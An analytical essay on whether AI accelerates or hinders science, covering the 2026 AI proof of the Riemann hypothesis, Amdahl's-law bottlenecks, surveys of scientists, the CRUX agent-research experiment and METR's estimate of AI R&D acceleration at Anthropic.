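Even error-free AI could hold science back if it made good predictions without improving anyone's understanding. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to the old astronomy that placed the Earth at the centre of the universe. When a planet strayed from its predicted path, astronomers added an epicycle, a small extra circle in its orbit. The resulting model was very complicated but also very accurate, so a rival theory could not have replaced it by making better predictions. The theory that the planets move around the Sun prevailed because it offered a much simpler explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that AI will produce the equivalent of epicycles in many fields, keeping flawed theories in use for longer.

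The analogy shows that accurate prediction isn't enough for scientific progress, but not that it hinders progress. Kepler's accurate description of the planets' orbits helped Newton explain them. AI would slow science in this way only if its good predictions discouraged people from looking for a better theory. That may happen where researchers advance their careers by making accurate predictions, but Narayanan and Kapoor present no measurements of it.

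Narayanan and Kapoor give a modern example of prediction without explanation. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a model on planetary orbits (10 million, according to Narayanan and Kapoor). The model predicted orbits well, even in solar systems outside its training data. To test whether it had learned Newton's law of gravity, Vafa and colleagues gave it a small amount of new information and examined how it extrapolated. The forces it predicted followed a "nonsensical force law".

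This is good evidence that a model can predict orbits without representing the law behind them, but weaker evidence about AI in general, because Vafa and colleagues studied a model trained for one kind of prediction. Today's leading systems can also write arguments that people can examine, at least in principle. In 2026 they produced so many mathematical arguments that people became less worried about AI giving answers without reasons and more worried that nobody had read the reasons it gave.

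### Thurston's deserted field

Narayanan and Kapoor take their main example of lost understanding from the mathematician William Thurston. As a graduate student he worked on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He proved the most prominent theorems so quickly that mathematicians began advising each other to avoid the field, saying he was "cleaning it out". Students stopped entering it. Thurston thought many interesting questions remained, and that neighbouring fields would have advanced faster if people had kept working on foliations.

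Narayanan and Kapoor say the exodus happened because Thurston's papers were hard to understand and because mathematicians got credit for proving theorems rather than understanding them. AI could have the same effect on a larger scale, by solving the problems that give people a reason to learn a subject. They compare this to using a forklift at the gym, which defeats the purpose of lifting weights.

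Thurston's story is one man's recollection, and a human proved the theorems in it. It therefore suggests that a field can suffer when answers arrive faster than explanations, whether a person or an AI finds them. The AI proofs of 2026 are a much larger test of this.

### The proofs of 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI system Claude. The hypothesis is that prime numbers, though they seem random, never stray far from an expected distribution. Yates (2026) reports in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the organisations behind Lean confirmed the proof within a day. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, which no person has read through. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," said the mathematician Kevin Buzzard.

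Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that mathematicians want more from a proof than certainty. Duede also led the count of AI papers that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. De Toffoli and Duede say proofs have traditionally contained ideas that mathematicians can grasp and pass on. These ideas help the discipline grow and let a mathematician, in principle, check a result without trusting anyone else. A computer can confirm a formal proof without anyone gaining such insight.

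This is a strong argument that a machine-checked proof doesn't by itself bring understanding, but it doesn't show that the triumph is "empty". Yates notes that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results of the form "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...". Those conclusions now hold, even if no one understands why the hypothesis is true.

Three months earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had warned in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that a verified proof of a major result might soon appear that no human could explain. He divides problem solving into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, absorbing it into other mathematicians' work, and eventually putting it in textbooks in its most natural form. AI speeds up the early stages most, so Tao expects "proof indigestion". He wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to solve a problem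 and more for explaining, reviewing and reworking proofs. As a rule of thumb, he considers a proof incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even if a computer has verified it.

Tao also warns against explanations that are too smooth. In a human-written proof, an unusually careful passage or an apology often shows where the author struggled, and so where the reader should slow down. AI polishing can remove these signs and leave a text that is "easy to read and hard to learn from".

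In the ten days after Alpöge's announcement, mathematicians began the later stages. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof to about 300,000 lines and added a reading guide. Michael Rubinstein had AI systems write a 265-page explanation, then a 45-page outline of the shorter proof. Jimmie Adriazola produced a 73-page account that states which steps are still taken on trust. Bartosz Naskręcki built an interactive map of the proof, linked line by line to the Lean code. The company Axiom extended the method to related problems, as McBurnett also reports. This is the opposite of what happened to foliations, but ten days is too short to know whether people will understand the proof deeply.

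Some mathematicians expect AI to do much of this work. McBurnett describes an essay by Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT. They imagine AI agents turning a vast library of machine-found mathematics into a form people can follow, with mathematicians as its interpreters. They predict that the culture of competing to prove theorems first will end, and they want mathematicians to gain recognition for explaining and teaching instead. Etingof has consulted part-time for Anthropic since July 2026, though he says he already held these views.

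The response to Alpöge's proof shows that people can start digesting an AI proof within days, and that AI can help. But the Riemann hypothesis is famous, so it attracts volunteers. De Toffoli and Duede note that OpenAI released hundreds of solutions to open problems in October alone. Tao describes dozens of AI proofs of lesser problems in an online database, many of which no expert has yet offered to check. Understanding is most likely to fall behind on such results, because few people will get credit for studying them. So far, events in mathematics in 2026 support Narayanan and Kapoor's concern about rewards more than their fear that AI will drive people out of a field.

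### When the goal is an outcome

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that pure mathematics is an extreme case, because understanding is its main purpose. In weather forecasting or the synthesis of new materials, the goal is a practical result. A forecast that gives people time to prepare for a storm is valuable even if nobody can explain how the model produced it. Forecasters also learn within days whether a forecast was right, so they would soon discover an error like the one in the civil war papers.

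Most fields lie in between. The COVID-19 models also had a practical goal, but a hospital can't safely test a diagnostic tool just by using it on patients. When feedback is slow or dangerous to get, scientists need to understand a model well enough to judge when it will fail. Even in weather forecasting, they may need a better theory to handle conditions unlike those in past data.

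## Whether faster tasks add up to faster research

Even if AI made no errors and people understood everything it found, research might not speed up much. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a bottleneck, the slowest necessary step in a process, limits the whole however fast the other steps become. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they apply Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science:

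overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

A project's overall speed-up depends on the share of the work that gets faster and how many times faster it gets. In an invented example, a project takes ten weeks and AI does 60% of the work ten times faster. Those six weeks shrink to 0.6, but the other four don't change, so the project takes 4.6 weeks and goes about 2.2 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take four weeks, which is 2.5 times faster.

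The result depends heavily on AI's share of the work. If AI could do 95% of it ten times faster, the whole project would go almost seven times faster. The formula applies only if researchers carry out the same steps as before. A chemist who can simulate thousands of compounds may choose better ones to make in the laboratory, and so need fewer slow experiments.

Bottlenecks alone can't make research slower than it was. In the ten-week example, AI would have to create more than 5.4 weeks of extra work, such as checking its output, for the project to take longer than before. The bottleneck argument therefore explains why science might speed up less than scientists' tasks do. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI may slow science also depends on their other arguments.

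### What scientists say about their own work

Two AI companies have studied how scientists use AI. The first study, *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), combined about 15 million anonymised interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models and a survey of over 600 scientists. The team came from Google, Google DeepMind, MIT and other universities. Nearly half of the scientists surveyed used AI every day. On average, they reported saving almost seven hours a week and putting most of that time back into research. For someone who works 45 hours a week, that is a speed-up of about 1.2 times.

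The scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, a lot of time spent checking AI's output and a shift towards safer questions. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottlenecks are moving to physical experiments and validation.

All three leaders of the study work for Google or Google DeepMind, which benefit if scientists believe that AI saves time. The seven-hour figure is also the scientists' own estimate. The companies' interest gives less reason to doubt the backlog, which makes AI look less useful. The backlog fits the bottleneck argument well, although a longer list of hypotheses could still help scientists who can tell which ones are worth testing. The shift towards safer questions is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about progress, because extra laboratory capacity would not correct it.

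OpenAI published the second study in November 2026. It covered 1,819 academic scientists, and reading and writing made up over half of their use of AI. Of those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to make discovery faster, but the survey didn't measure whether it had, and OpenAI sells AI tools to scientists. The figures on use are more informative. Faster reading and writing help scientists finish papers but don't shorten experiments.

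### Many papers, few new ideas

AI research should be easier to speed up than most fields because its experiments run on computers, so researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless doubted that the field's progress matched its output. The number of AI papers was doubling in under two years, but they thought a better sign of progress was how often new central ideas replaced old ones. By that standard the field had a poor record, because researchers cluster around popular ideas. Researchers neglected neural networks, the basis of today's AI, for decades. More recently, most have worked with a single design, the transformer, despite its known limitations. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that the field might be an example of Chu and Evans's finding that it is harder for new ideas to catch on in fields with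 many papers.

Neural networks are a good example of the harm herding can do. But how often a field replaces its ideas is a poor measure of what it can achieve. AI systems went from writing passable essays to proving famous conjectures within a few years, while the transformer remained dominant. Researchers may have missed something better, and much of the improvement came from spending more on computing. Even so, people can now do things with AI that they couldn't do before, which is one of the two kinds of progress that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about. It is less clear whether there has been much progress of the other kind, which is understanding AI better.

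### From delegated tasks to an intelligence explosion

AI companies now use their own systems for much of this research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that each engineer was producing eight times as much code as before. By September Claude's share was over 90%, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). That month Anthropic also published a chart of how far it had automated its research and development. Using ratings from its own models, the company estimated that Claude had led 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The highest level on the chart, which appears to mean full autonomy on a task, was still at zero.

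Some readers took the chart as a sign of an approaching intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster until it far surpasses people. In a note that September, Narayanan responded that people tend to conflate six separate things. He lists them without defining each one, so the table gives a reasonable interpretation of each.

| Step | What it would mean in an AI company | Why the next step might not follow |
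|---|---|---|
| Delegating tasks | Researchers hand tasks to AI | They may have to correct or redo the work |
| Automating tasks | AI completes the tasks by itself | People still decide which tasks to do and how they fit together |
| Automating the process | AI runs whole projects | More results may not include better ideas |
| Faster progress | Better AI systems arrive sooner | People may still be a necessary part of the work |
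| Recursive self-improvement | AI systems build better AI systems in a loop | Limits outside the AI, such as computing power, may slow the loop |
| Intelligence explosion | AI far surpasses people in a short time | |

Narayanan's main precedent is software engineering. In 2025 many people expected output to rise enormously, and engineers to become obsolete, once AI could write nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point, but according to Narayanan they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much users have gained.

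*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, an essay on Narayanan and Kapoor's website, describes a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. With AI agents, they wrote eight times as many lines of code but made only 30% more releases. The essay explains this by dividing the work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something the team can answer for. AI has mainly sped up the building. If eight times the code means that coding went eight times faster, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of 1.3 times when coding was about a quarter of the work. A quarter is plausible, since the essay cites studies in which developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time on coding.

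Releases are a crude measure, because one release can contain far more than another. AI research also differs from software engineering because a better AI model can help its developers build a better successor, which a better accounting program doesn't do. Narayanan says people should expect the precedent to hold by default, though it isn't guaranteed to.

He also worries that AI will make the production-progress paradox worse in AI research itself. If everyone uses the same or similar models, their ideas will become more alike over time. He suspects it is too early to tell whether this will hurt companies that rely heavily on AI-led research. That similarity is a reason to expect fewer new directions in the long run, but it doesn't rule out years of rapid improvement in the current direction.

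Narayanan also predicts that people will remain the bottleneck. He thinks companies can hand over anything they understand well enough to specify as a task, but people will still do the work between tasks, which is essential and hard to formalise. He welcomes this because it gives people enough points of contact with the process to stay in control. He would rather governments regulate fully closed loops of self-improvement than limit computing power. One weakness in his argument is that what people can specify changes as AI improves, and a system that can work from a vague request needs less specification. The work between tasks may therefore shrink until it is no longer a bottleneck.

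### Two papers written by agents

In an experiment called CRUX, Narayanan and Kapoor's team tested whether AI can run a whole research project. As *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes, the team gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data receives inputs unlike the data it learned from. Because neither paper was public, the agents couldn't look up the answers.

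Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing credits, and full web access. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave the persona paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents managed all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They also began with hypotheses much like the original authors' own, but gave up on them too early. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a handful of signals, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

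The agents could also ask AI reviewers for feedback. Their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the problems the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve of their co-authors for predictions beforehand. The median respondent gave the agents a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance. The co-authors were too pessimistic about the engineering, as nine of the eleven who answered expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. When the team repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, it saw nearly all the same failures.

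This is direct evidence that AI could do the tasks of research in mid-2026 without being able to run the process well. But it comes from two papers, and the reviewers, who had their own preferred answers, knew that AI had written the submissions. The original authors had also spent months on their questions, which would make the comparison unfair if the agents had run out of time. However, the agents stopped early and used a 24-hour extension without changing their approach.

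The failures may not last. If AI reviewers can reliably recognise bad research, developers could use their verdicts to train AI to do better research. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewers were reliable, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. They plan to test newer models on more papers. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how much progress in AI depends on open-ended research rather than on steadily improving a score.

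### How much faster is Anthropic improving its models?

The strongest evidence against Narayanan's expectations comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team studied internal test results for released and unreleased models, data on computing and staff, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace.

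Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR mainly used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic sped up more than its rivals, but METR also considered that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low.

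METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. On a simple reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2. AI would then have made progress about 1.7 times faster.

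Outsiders can't check much of this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis is the part that would help most in judging Narayanan's argument.

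Doubling the pace of overall progress probably requires speeding up researchers much more than twofold. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, sets out the calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Better models come from both better algorithms and more computing power, so if only the algorithms improve faster, they must improve about two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must increase by the square of the desired speed-up, or four to nine times. Each improvement is also harder to find than the last, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve.

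Cotra presents this as a sign of how powerful AI has become, but it also shows the effect of bottlenecks, since researchers who work ten times faster only double the pace. Cotra's model has no ceiling, whereas under Amdahl's law the gains from speeding up the same tasks eventually run out. In her model, a hundred times the labour with the same computing power would make algorithms improve ten times as fast, before allowing for harder problems. If Cotra's model is closer to the truth, AI research could keep accelerating even though limited computing power holds it back.

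METR's result bears mainly on the link between automation and faster progress in Narayanan's chain. It is evidence that AI's work on research tasks is already making models improve faster, even though people still direct the process. It also gives some support to recursive self-improvement, because Anthropic's models are helping to build better ones. But one period of faster improvement doesn't show that the rate will keep rising, as an intelligence explosion would require.

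It is harder to settle whether the improvement counts as progress in Narayanan's sense, since he thinks progress becomes clear only in retrospect. Taken strictly, that standard would exclude any benchmark result, but it would also prevent anyone from testing his prediction until years later. Higher scores count as progress if people can do more with the models, though not as better understanding of how AI works. The proofs of 2026 show that some of the gains extend well beyond benchmarks. Gaining twice as many points a year is twice the progress only if each point represents an equally valuable advance.

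Narayanan and Kapoor had expected rapid progress where success is easy to verify, such as in making AI systems more efficient, but doubted that it would lead to broad self-improvement. METR's finding about well-defined tasks is therefore compatible with their view, though a doubling is more than the software precedent's moderate gains would suggest.

### Will AI research follow mathematics?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research will follow the same course as mathematics, where AI learned to prove a famous conjecture faster than many people expected. Such a proof also takes original ideas and the willingness to abandon a dead end, so his argument seriously challenges anyone who relies on the agents' failures in CRUX.

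A computer can check a mathematical proof, which gives developers a clear signal for training. AI research shares this advantage only in part, because a computer can check whether a new method raises a score but not whether the score measures anything worthwhile. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newer tests of skills relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the tests and said the results didn't surprise him. The results suggest that Patel's comparison applies best to the parts of AI research with a clear measure of success.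 If those parts are enough to produce much better models, AI research could still accelerate sharply without AI developing good judgment about what to study.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the forecasts themselves are too optimistic. He compares them with data from OpenAI and Google on how long a task their AI can complete in real research, with an 80% chance of success. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and the gap grew between June and October 2026. The gap is good reason to distrust forecasts that treat a benchmark score as a measure of real research ability. It doesn't refute METR's estimate, because models can improve twice as fast as before and still be much worse at real research than benchmarks imply.
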